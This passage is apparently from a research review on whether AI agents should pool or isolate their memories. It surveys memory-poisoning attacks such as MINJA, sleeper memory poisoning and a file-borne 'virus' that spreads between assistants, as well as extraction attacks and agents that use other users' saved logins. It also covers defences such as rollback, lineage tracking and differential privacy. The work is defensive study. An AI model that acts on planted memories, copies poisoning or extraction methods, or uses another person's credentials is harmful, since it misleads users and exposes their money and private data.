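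GitHub tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code. It reports that the agents noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory every time. This is encouraging, but the planted memories were very easy to catch because they cited lines that were irrelevant or didn't exist. A capable attacker would cite real code that appeared to support the claim, or get a misleading comment into the code first.

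In A/B tests, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. Both differences are statistically significant, and they are rare evidence from a live product. But because the comparison was with no memory at all, the tests don't separate the benefit of sharing memories among contributors from the benefit of remembering anything, and they don't show whether the citations helped.

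Citations work unusually well for code because the repository is the final authority on what it contains. If a memory claims that three files share a version number, an agent can confirm or refute it by reading the files. Birch's returns address would pass a citation check, as it would pass ConsistencyGate, because the fraudster's page does give that address. Citations could work for a supplier's address if the system accepted only sources with some authority over the fact, such as a signed contract.

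### Undoing a bad entry

Records of origin also help after somebody discovers that an entry is false. Deleting the returns address from Birch's memory isn't enough if the agent has already copied it into a supplier profile and a routine for returning parts. If the system records lineage, meaning which entries derive from which, it can find those copies even if their wording has changed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, built a memory system that tracks which entries were derived from which. When someone revokes an entry, MemTX finds everything derived from it, directly or through other entries. It revokes conclusions that relied on the entry and quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies so that the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources. For an action such as a shipment, it only records that the action needs reversing or, if that is impossible, that the harm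 has already happened.

MemTX also tries to prevent such actions. A new entry starts out tentative, and the system commits it only after checking its evidence, its dates, whether it conflicts with existing entries and whether someone is revoking one of its sources. The agent can't take an irreversible action while relevant writes are uncommitted. The false address could pass all these checks if nothing in memory contradicted it, so Birch would still need the rollback.

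Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other systems on 90 cases, 60 of which contained traps such as a corrupted tool result or an outdated update. MemTX completed 75.6% to 95.6% of the cases, depending on the model, and came first with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, it was statistically tied with a rival that they had given a similar rollback. Removing the rollback from MemTX lowered its score by about 11 percentage points. In a separate test of 24 refund decisions, MemTX was the only system that never caused a harmful refund with any model. Li and colleagues wrote the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to handle, so these figures probably overstate its performance.

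In one group of cases from a harder set of tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine systems failed every case with every model. MemTX can block such a copy if the agent declares where the content came from, but even GPT-5.5 copied it without doing so. Rollback also misses undeclared copies, because it follows only the links that somebody recorded.

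A system can record the links between entries itself instead of trusting the agent to declare them. Ouyang and Hou's software treats the entries that the agent most recently retrieved as possible parents of whatever it writes next. This catches undeclared copying from memory, but if every possible parent counts, revoking the false address would also disable notes that didn't use it but were written while it was in the context window. Label creep and excessive rollback both occur because the system can't be sure which entries influenced which.

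*ClawMMU* proposes a way to handle copies that are hard to find, such as those in backups and search indexes. Each source has a counter that starts at 0, and every entry derived from the source stores the counter's current value. When the owner revokes the source, the counter goes up by one. An old copy of Birch's supplier profile would still contain a 0 for the fraudster's page, so the system would detect the mismatch when it next loaded the profile and stop trusting it. The system keeps the live counters outside the backups, so restoring an old backup can't make the address valid again. Nobody has yet built or tested this design.

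A system without lineage can still return to an earlier state. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different system with a similar name, records which version of each fact is active before an update. If the update goes wrong, the system restores that whole record without needing to know which entries changed. In tests with deliberately damaged stores, this recovered the complete earlier state, whereas undoing a single entry left a mixture of old and new. The method suits faults that are found quickly. Birch might not learn about the false address until weeks later, when the supplier complained about missing parts, and going back to the day before the agent read the page would also erase everything useful the agent had learned since.

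## How easily attackers reach memory, and how far isolation contains them

Supporters of isolation expect a planted entry to harm only the user whose agent stored it, while supporters of pooling can hope that thousands of honest entries will crowd it out. Whether either is right depends on how the attacker reaches the memory. The attacker may be another customer of the same shared store, or someone who only publishes a web page that a private agent happens to read. An attack can also spread through files that people pass from one private agent to another.

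### Another user of a shared store

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that any user of a shared memory store could carry out. The attacker can't edit the memory and only asks questions that lead the agent into faulty reasoning, which the agent saves as a record of past work. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves that record as an example and repeats the mistake. A question about one hospital patient could return another patient's prescriptions.

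The tests covered agents for hospital records, shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries put a malicious record into memory. The attack success rate, here the share of victims' later queries that produced the attacker's reasoning, averaged 76.8% and ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. The hospital and shopping agents answered unrelated queries about as well as before, so an operator who watched only overall quality would probably miss the attack.

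The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Each store began with at most four records, and the 30 to 50 benign queries the researchers mixed in had nothing to do with the victim's patient or product, so almost every relevant record came from the attacker.

In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried the attack on a hospital agent whose memory already held six legitimate entries: four general health queries and two correct records about the victim. The attack success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama still stored nearly all the poisoned entries, but followed the legitimate ones when it answered.

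This protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries from its memory. With ten entries instead of three, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. The experiment used only one pair of patients, and its agent matched queries by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Most current systems compare meanings instead.

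### Whether honest entries dilute poison

Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital with millions of records would be very hard to attack. Their result doesn't establish this, because an agent reads only the K entries that best match a query. A poisoned entry p reaches the model for a query q if fewer than K other entries match better:

|{e : sim(e, q) > sim(p, q)}| < K

where sim measures how closely an entry matches the query. Honest entries about other subjects don't count, however many there are. Ten thousand notes about invoices would leave the fraudster's returns address as easy to find as before. A few notes giving the supplier's real address could push it out, but the support agent's store has none.

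The evidence fits this account fairly well. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, attack success on patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest that questions about different patients look so alike that honest records easily outrank malicious ones. On their other two datasets, which covered medication and shopping, success stayed above 80%.

In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger shared stores, with about 5,800 honest records for the hospital agent and 2,000 each for the shopping and coding agents. The attacker's records made up at most about 1.5% of any store. MINJA still succeeded in 60% and 66% of cases on the two hospital datasets, but in only 9% for shopping and 30% for coding. The paper's new attack succeeded in 59% to 93% of cases. It worked with several ways of matching entries to queries, although Chen and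 colleagues list pure edit distance as a boundary case for both attacks. Sunil and colleagues may therefore have found such strong protection partly because of how their agent searched its memory.

Diluting poison with unpoisoned memories is no more reliable when the memory belongs to one user. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) increased an agent's unpoisoned memories from 100 to 3,000. The agent retrieved the poison less often, but still used it as the attacker intended in 59% to 69% of cases.

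### Screening entries from other users

Honest entries can't be relied on to crowd out poisoned ones, so a shared store needs some other protection. Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that gives each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based partly on whether its code is safe and relevant to the question. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates it scored, so it kept useful entries out of the memory along with poisoned ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were poisoned, a false promotion rate of 66%.

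The paper concludes that developers must set the threshold carefully to avoid both failures. In the Gemini run, however, no threshold could have separated the accepted malicious entries from the honest ones, because the model gave them all a score of exactly 1.0. Every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less, so moving the threshold anywhere between those scores would have changed nothing.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with a model that audits each record before the agent stores it. The audit cut MINJA's success rate to between 0% and 15%, but the newer attack still succeeded in 57% to 91% of cases. On one pair of patients, the detectors that never flagged a legitimate record caught at most 3.3% of the newer attack's records. Detectors that caught at least 40% of the attack's records also flagged at least 20% of the legitimate ones.

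A defence that compares memories after retrieval did somewhat better. It caught 75.6% of poisoned entries but also flagged 44.9% of honest ones. Withholding every flagged entry would multiply the odds that a remaining entry is honest by only about 2.3. Checks on single entries might also miss the attack in *MemIncept* (2026), which uses sets of harmless-looking queries that together bias an agent.

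### Outside content read by a private agent

Separate stores would keep MINJA's records away from other users, but they don't stop an agent from reading a malicious page while working for its own user. Dash and colleagues measured this risk with MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases that excludes shared stores. On average across OpenClaw and Hermes, 50.46% of attacks got a malicious instruction into memory. This attack success rate doesn't measure whether the agent later acted on the instruction.

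In new sessions, entries that had reached memory influenced 17.40% of responses to related questions on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the writing and influence rates for each type of attack, then averaging, gives an overall chance of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes that an attack both reaches memory and influences a later response. The 50.46% figure therefore doesn't show the large difference between the two agents.

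The false returns address is an example of an attack that presents a plausible fact without any instruction. OpenClaw stored such facts in 8.33% of cases and Hermes in 64.50%. Existing detectors of planted instructions offer limited help. The best of the four tested caught 84% of attacks with overt signs of manipulation and 42.5% of those without.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user that stays dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant. The study tested 500 false memories about things such as preferences and beliefs, and 200 meant to change an agent's actions. The table shows how often each model stored the false memory, and how often it used one that was later retrieved for a related request.

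| Model | Preference written | Action written | Preference used | Action used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

After a memory was written, a separate model had to select it before it could be used. The model did so in 90% to 98% of related conversations but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Across all three stages (writing, selection and use), the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions. Its success rate in unrelated conversations never exceeded 5%. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the 60% to 89% range for actions as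 a share of successful injections, but the full paper counts only memories that had been retrieved.

Claude rarely stored false memories about actions, but once one was in its context, it followed the memory in 60% of related tasks. Some of the differences between models came from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it ran in a set-up modelled on Claude's.

Instructions not to save such material helped some models much more than others. The best set cut the rate at which Kimi saved preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini still stored none of the false memories.

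These tests measure whether a planted memory works in one later conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent memory systems over much longer sequences of tasks. In the most demanding test, each agent started with memories from about 50 honest conversations, then encountered one piece of poisoned content and continued working with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Memory system | Runs in which poison was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it affected | Runs affected at least once |
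|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The honest conversations did dilute the poison here. With Letta, for example, they cut the share of later tasks that retrieved it from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the attack stopped working altogether. But even a low rate per task can affect many runs over time. Memora's poison affected about one later task in 19 but reached nearly half the runs, which averaged about 21 tasks after the poison arrived.

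Private memories can also accumulate copies of a planted instruction, because an agent may retrieve the instruction, follow it, and save a record of doing so. In a test with stronger attacks and no earlier conversations, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison received at least one such copy. This strengthens the case for recording each memory's lineage.

### Files passed between private agents

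Poison can also spread between agents that share no memory and never communicate. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people who exchanged reports, code and other files. Each person had an assistant that kept a private memory and acted only when its user asked it to read, write or edit something. The researchers put an attack in one file. To spread, the attack had to enter an assistant's memory, stay there until that assistant wrote a new file, and then enter the memory of another assistant that read the new file.

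In the table, an assistant counts as infected if its memory contains the attacker's goal, such as favouring a brand or repeatedly running particular software. Infection from the original file is the first hop, and each further assistant in a chain adds another hop. The last column comes from three larger simulations, each with 30 people and three poisoned files.

| Model | Assistants infected | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Assistants infected in larger groups |
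|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 90–100% |

The paper also estimates p, the chance that a chain continues from one hop to the next. If S(1) is the chance of infecting anyone, the chance of reaching hop h is

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1)

With GPT-5.6 Luna, p was 0.71, so the share of surviving chains halved about every two hops. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, p was 0.98, and by the same formula the share would halve about every 34 hops. The 34-hop figure extrapolates well beyond the data, since even the larger simulations had no chain longer than eight hops.

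Spread depended more on how often assistants read infected files than on how well they resisted them. Infected files made up 18% to 55% of a clean assistant's reads, depending on the model, and reading one infected the assistant 69% to 100% of the time. A few popular files caused much of the spread. In one of the larger runs, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the next infected file it reads can reinfect it.

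These results rely on an online service, run by the attacker, that keeps the attack intact as it moves between files. Preventing assistants from contacting unfamiliar services would block this version. An attack that used no service, tested only on DeepSeek V4-Flash, infected 21% of assistants under a stricter definition of infection, which requires the memory to preserve both the goal and the means of spreading it. The networks were synthetic, so real offices might have more or fewer opportunities for infection.

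Better models may make the attack harder to develop without preventing it. Finding a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, compared with 109 for the easiest model. The researchers stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop.

### Evidence from real products

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks on the public websites of three commercial assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results show that the weakness exists outside simulations, but not how often a typical attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. They also checked only whether the assistant stored the memory.

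Li and colleagues reproduced delayed attacks in OpenCode, a real coding agent, using actual file, database and web operations. They used isolated test workspaces and synthetic data, so this too was a demonstration. In their main simulated tests, delayed attacks worked even on models that resisted most attacks within a single interaction. A developer who tests only for immediate misbehaviour could therefore miss delayed attacks.

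There is much less evidence of use by real attackers. Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but don't separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks on actual users. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts aimed at manipulating AI readers that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The count is evidence of attempts, but doesn't show how many agents stored the instructions or acted on them.

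### What isolation contains

Isolation stops an attack like MINJA from reaching other users if the system identifies each user correctly. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack a victim's account, though they didn't test this. Each hijacked account would still expose only one user's memory, whereas a single successful write to a shared store can reach everyone.

Isolation also greatly reduces the reach of a malicious page that few agents read. Suppose the agents of ten firms out of 1,000 read the fraudster's page, and each independently stores the false address at the rate Dash and colleagues found for plausible facts. With private memories, the expected number of firms storing the address is 0.8 at OpenClaw's rate and 6.5 at Hermes's. If all 1,000 firms shared one store, a single write would expose them all, and the expected number exposed would be about 580 at OpenClaw's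 rate and practically 1,000 at Hermes's.

The advantage of private memories shrinks when many agents read the same page. If the fraudster changed the address on the supplier's own website and all 1,000 agents read it, private memories would still leave about 83 firms exposed at OpenClaw's rate and 645 at Hermes's. Someone would also have to delete the address from each memory store separately.

Isolation mostly just slows attacks carried by files. In the larger simulations, about one new assistant became infected every two time steps, because each infection happened only once somebody read the right file. An operator could use the delay to screen the most widely shared files or restrict which outside services assistants may contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a classifier that checks whether an instruction in memory seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every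 infected memory from the main attack and 4 of 24 harmless ones.

Isolation can't help Birch, because its own agent stored the false address, but a record of where the address came from still could. Such records would be less useful against a malicious customer who shares a memory store with others. Alder's fix and the attacker's entry would both be labeled as coming from another customer's session, so a rule strict enough to block the attacker's entry would also block Alder's fix.

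## Whether a lesson can be separated from the user it came from

Alder's fix is safe to share because it contains steps for repairing an export and nothing about Alder. Few lessons are so free of user details. While working out the fix, the agent also rounds invoices to whole euros, reads Alder's files and logs in to Alder's accounts, and any of this can end up in the same memory entry. Pooling lessons is safe only if a system can remove these details and keep the repair steps.

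The pooling systems had some success at separating lessons from users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* describes agents that read preferences only from their own user's store. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, at most 0.02% of checks found a planted private fact where other users could read it. But those facts were distinct items, such as a birth date on a form, and a user's habit can be much harder to remove when it is part of the method.

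### Habits inside a method

The hospital agent that wrongly reused one user's meaning of "last year" comes from experiments by Yang and colleagues on unintentional cross-user contamination. They wrote 34 conventions by hand, each sensible for the user who states it but wrong for another user. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent could already do correctly, then ran every task with and without the earlier user's session in the shared memory. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which adding that session changed the result.

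Both agents ran GPT-4o. One worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see everyone's past conversations. The other wrote code to answer questions about two collections of hospital records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and its memory stored each question with the code that answered it. The last column of the table shows the overall rate when a model rewrote each session before the system stored it.

| Shared memory | Meaning of a term | Way of transforming data | Way of working | Overall | Overall, with rewriting |
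|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack conversations | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |
| eICU questions and code | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III questions and code | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |

These rates are high partly by design. The hospital agent's memory held only five entries, the agent read four of them, and the later questions closely resembled the earlier ones. The experiment therefore shows what happens once an agent reads a misleading convention, not how often customers of a real product would encounter one. It also used a fairly old model.

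Many of the errors would be hard to notice. On eICU without rewriting, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. In one case, the agent had learned to report "zero" or "nonzero" for one user's dashboard, and it then answered "nonzero" when another user asked how many hospital visits a patient had made. That user would see that something was wrong, but someone who received a ranking based on the wrong way of counting would not.

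The rewriting model kept the task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and removed anything that applied only to the original user. If it couldn't separate the two, it stored nothing. This nearly solved the problem in Slack, where a convention exists only as text. It worked less well for the hospital agent because the model cleaned the wording of each record but did not change the code.

For example, one user asked for only the size of the change in a patient's respiration, not its direction. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the last reading with the first. The rewriting model deleted the user's request from the record, so the record seemed to contain nothing specific to that user. When a later user asked for the ordinary, signed change, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

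Rounding is usually one function call, which a code-aware checker could in principle find and remove. A way of working affects the whole program, including which tables it joins and in what order, so there's no one line to delete. Rewriting reduced errors of this kind only from 64% to 50% on eICU and from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III. It probably helped less on MIMIC-III, whose tables are more complicated, because the agent copied stored code more often there.

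Even the successful results may overstate how well rewriting would work in practice. The instructions to the rewriting model listed many of the conventions in the test, such as rounding, giving only the month of a date and counting each patient once, and a developer wouldn't have such a list for real customers. Yang and colleagues measured only contamination, so their results don't show how much useful content the rewriting removed.

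One suggestion is for the agent to store a cleaned description of the task and write new code each time. If Alder's agent wrote a script that repairs exports and rounds every total, Cedar's agent would get a description of the repair without the rounding. But it would have to work out the script again, which storing the script was meant to avoid.

### Private details attached to useful facts

Suppose an employee can't attend a meeting at ten because of a medical appointment. The colleague arranging the meeting needs to know that the employee is unavailable, but not why. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent shared by several people can make this distinction. Its benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios and labels every fact by whether the task requires it and which users may know it.

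In one test, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol could see every fact and had strong instructions to protect privacy. It passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of facts that merely looked relevant to the decision. The model could evidently recognise private information but often failed to remove it from a sentence it needed. This is a serious problem for pooling lessons, because a lesson normally comes with the circumstances in which somebody learned it.

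Gupta and colleagues counted a disclosure if it happened in any of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower. They also measured what the agent collected before it decided, which could include details that never reached the final reply. Both choices are reasonable for a memory system, since anything an agent writes down once may stay in memory.

The best separate filter on the collected facts cut inappropriate disclosures by the GPT-5.6 Sol agent from 24.8% to about 6%, but it also lowered the share of required facts that the agent collected from 97.0% to 77.9%.

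Gupta and colleagues also gave each user a separate agent that held only that user's information and had to ask the other agents for anything else. Averaged over eight models, inappropriate disclosures fell from 36.8% to 19.0%. But between 10% and 34% of the facts that a user was not supposed to know still reached that user's agent. The agents also often failed to ask for what they needed, so with GPT-5.6 Sol they collected only 53.9% of the required facts.

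Adding memory helped agents collect the facts they needed but also exposed more hidden facts to the wrong users. When each agent had a private store and access to a shared one, the share of required facts it collected rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the privacy instructions. The share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. Agents sent fewer messages because they could look things up in the shared store, and many of the disclosures moved there. Some of these cases are debatable, since human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for who may know what only 80.6% of the time. The memory also lasted for just one task, so the test doesn't measure how disclosures build up over months.

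Checking each entry separately would also miss information that entries reveal only in combination. Suppose one shared lesson refers to a firm with 14 warehouses that had to export five years of invoices for outside reviewers, and another refers to a firm with 14 warehouses that is moving its staff to a competitor's email system. Neither lesson reveals that Alder is about to be sold, but anyone who reads both could guess it.

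Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 synthetic cases of this kind, in which no single session reveals a sensitive connection but the full history does. They note that a system can't always identify what to protect when it writes an entry, because the entry that makes the connection inferable may not exist yet. In a test on some of the cases, removing the clues that linked the sessions could change whether the agent stated the connection, even with every individual fact still visible. For Alder, that would mean deleting the number of warehouses, which looks like the least sensitive detail in either lesson.

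### Using somebody else's account

An entry may also let the agent act with a user's authority. If the agent saves Alder's password for a shipping website while repairing an export, it could later log in to Alder's account while working for Cedar. Cedar's staff could then end up buying supplies with Alder's money, even if the login reveals nothing to them.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents using a shared memory filled with 763 past logins. The logins came from the 99 simulated users of AppWorld, a test environment with working imitations of apps such as Amazon and Gmail. The researchers separately measured how often another user's login reached the agent's prompt, how often the agent acted with it, and how often the other user's account changed.

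For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent's prompt included somebody else's login, but agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used them in none of 60 runs when the memory described past sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Counting only what the agent retrieved would therefore have greatly overstated the danger of the shared store.

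The agents did much worse in a stress test where the memory lacked the user's own login for one app and presented another user's login as the user's own. All seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other user's account in 11% to 43%. Adding the user's own login next to the wrong one cut misuse from 31 of 35 runs to one with DeepSeek and none with Claude Sonnet 5. New customers therefore face the most risk, although they also gain the most from pooling.

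Some of the misuse passed the benchmark's checks. In one run, the agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests. In total, 29 runs counted as successes even though the agent had used somebody else's account, so a developer who tracked only completed tasks would have missed the misuse.

Naming each login's owner prevented nearly all of this misuse. When the memory described an "earlier session for" a named person and nothing else changed, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. The position and form of the name mattered. A label at the end of the line reduced misuse from 28 of 35 runs to none with Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. With the named notes, agents also completed three to five fewer tasks per model when the memory held only their own user's logins. Because unnamed notes in the same narrative format also led agents to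 look passwords up again, So and colleagues attribute at least part of the agents' greater caution to the format.

The owner's name recorded in the memory also has to be correct. When it was wrongly given as the current user's, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs with one wording and 32 with another, and Claude did so in 19 and 30. For this reason, So and colleagues want the system to take the owner from an authenticated session, and they treat the name as an addition to access control. In their tests, only separate stores kept other users' logins out of the prompt.

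Keeping the owner's name on a memory entry conflicts with the usual way of protecting privacy, which is to delete the name. The name helps an agent recognize that a login or a rounding rule belongs to someone else, but it also reveals whose it is. Without the name, the entry looks like general advice. Replacing the name with a label such as "another customer" might satisfy both aims for a habit like the rounding rule, but a password shouldn't be in the shared store at all.

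### Extracting what remains

An attacker may be able to read whatever the system fails to remove from its memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack called MEXTRA, in which an attacker who can only send queries gets an agent to output the past queries it has retrieved from memory. The researchers tested a hospital agent and a shopping agent, both running GPT-4o with 200 stored records. With 30 prompts, they extracted 50 past queries from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

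The attack extracted more records from a larger memory, but a smaller share of the total. It extracted 31 records (62%) when the hospital agent's memory held 50, and 59 (about 12%) when it held 500. Each prompt can reveal only the few records that the agent retrieves for it, so the attacker has to vary the prompts to reach other records. A later attack called ADAM, which Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) cite in *DP-MemView*, chooses its queries adaptively.

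Neither agent that MEXTRA targeted separated its memory by user. An ownership check like those in *MemLeak* would have limited the attacker to their own records, but it couldn't protect a store that everyone is allowed to read. That is a reason to share distilled lessons rather than complete sessions, as long as the distillation removes the private details.

Separate memories don't prevent every extraction attack either. *Isolated but Exposed* reports an attack in which an external tool receives private records from an agent while the agent is serving the user who owns them. The attack extracted up to 80.0% of a memory's records with unlimited uses, and 47.0% when the user triggered it only 20 times.

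### One limit on leakage and poisoning

The methods described so far all try to find and remove the harmful part of an entry. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one user's contributions can affect the store's output, whatever those contributions contain.

Let D be everything that users have contributed, and let D′ be the same except for one user's contributions. A system M, which produces either the shared entries or the answers based on them, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

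P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O)

For this to hold, the system must make some of its choices at random. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal, which is the non-interference that complete isolation provides. A very large ε allows almost any difference between them, as ordinary pooling does. When an agent answers Cedar, the limit should apply only to what other firms contributed, because Cedar's answer ought to depend on Cedar's own memory.

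Now suppose k users act together. Changing their contributions one user at a time takes k steps, and each step can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε. Together they can therefore multiply it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 0.5, one user can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Ten users together can change it by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148.

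This inequality limits both leakage and poisoning. To exploit leakage, someone might read the agent's answers to find out whether Alder is being sold. Any answer is at most 1.65 times as likely when Alder's entries mention the sale as when they don't. By Bayes' rule, the answer can change the odds of a sale by at most the same factor. A reader who thought a sale was 10% likely could end up thinking it at most 15.5% likely, provided that no other firm's entries depend on the sale.

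For poisoning, suppose Cedar's agent would send a parcel to the fraudster 0.1% of the time if the fraudster contributed nothing. With one account, the fraudster could raise this to at most about 0.16%, however convincing the entry they wrote.

| Users acting together, or sharing a secret | Largest factor, with ε = 0.5 | Harmful action that had a 0.1% chance | Reader's belief in a secret, starting at 10% |
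|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | at most 0.16% | at most 15.5% |
| 2 | 2.72 | at most 0.27% | at most 23.2% |
| 5 | 12.2 | at most 1.2% | at most 57.5% |
| 10 | 148 | at most 14.8% | at most 94.3% |

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved the poisoning half for machine learning. They give the attacker a cost J, which is never negative and is lower when the result is closer to what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes at most k items in the training data,

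J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean data)

An attacker who wants to reduce the cost to a hundredth has to change at least ln(100)/ε items, which means ten items when ε is 0.5. The proof of this bound uses only the definition of differential privacy, so it also applies to a differentially private memory store. In the paper's experiments, attacks on private learners worked once the attacker could change enough items, although they did less damage than the theorem allows.

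The protection depends on counting people correctly. A fraudster who can open ten accounts has the influence of ten users. If agents at a hundred firms read the same false web page, k is 100 and the limit is useless, even though every firm is honest.

The protection also depends on whether a system limits the influence of each record or of each user, and many systems limit only that of each record. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, note that if one fact affects k records, the general guarantee for that fact weakens from ε to kε. If Alder's planned sale appeared in ten sessions, an ε of 0.5 per record would allow the same factor of 148.

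Repeated answers also weaken the guarantee. If each answer has an ε of 0.5 and draws on Alder's entries afresh, ten answers together can change a reader's odds by a factor of up to 148. A system can avoid this by building a set of shared entries once, under the guarantee, and reusing it, since further processing doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the total ε still grows whenever the system learns from new sessions.

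### The price is the rare lesson

The limit applies to good lessons too. Suppose Cedar's agent would find the right fix 1% of the time without help. If only Alder knows the fix and ε is 0.5, sharing it can raise Cedar's chance to at most 1.65%. At least eight firms would have to contribute the fix before the chance could exceed 50%, and a real system might need many more.

A better algorithm can't remove this limitation. If one honest firm could teach Cedar's agent a new repair, one dishonest firm could teach it a harmful one, and an observer could tell from the agent's behaviour that some firm had contributed it. Differential privacy treats Alder's fix, Alder's secret and the fraudster's address the same way because it doesn't take their meaning into account.

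This removes much of what makes pooling attractive. Under a strict limit, agents would mostly learn what many firms already know, and the software company could put most of that in its manual.

Limiting each firm's influence also doesn't stop every habit from spreading. If most firms round their invoices to whole euros, a private system can still learn this habit and wrongly apply it to Cedar, which needs exact amounts.

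### Differential privacy in agent memory so far

Researchers have begun to apply differential privacy to retrieval and agent memory, usually for narrower purposes than sharing lessons. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang and Wang (2026) warn that adding differential privacy directly to a retrieval system can make its answers much less useful. Their method generates several responses, privately selects the keywords that occur most often, and gives those to the model. A keyword that appears in only one response is unlikely to be selected, so this method can also lose useful information. *Private-RAG* (2025) addresses the privacy loss that accumulates when a system answers many queries from one sensitive collection.

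*SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) comes closest to pooling. It simulates five organisations whose agents choose from a catalogue of 2,159 tools. The organisations jointly train a model to write realistic example requests for each tool, which help an agent match a new request to the right tool. They also publish noisy counts of how often people use each tool, but no organisation shares its actual requests.

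With an ε of 4, the share of requests for which a correct tool appeared among the agent's top five rose from 32.3% to 57.2% for tools that somebody had used before. In a second test, the private method scored 57.4% and using the real requests scored 58.9%, so privacy lowered the score only slightly for these tools on average. On another catalogue, the gain was only three to four percentage points.

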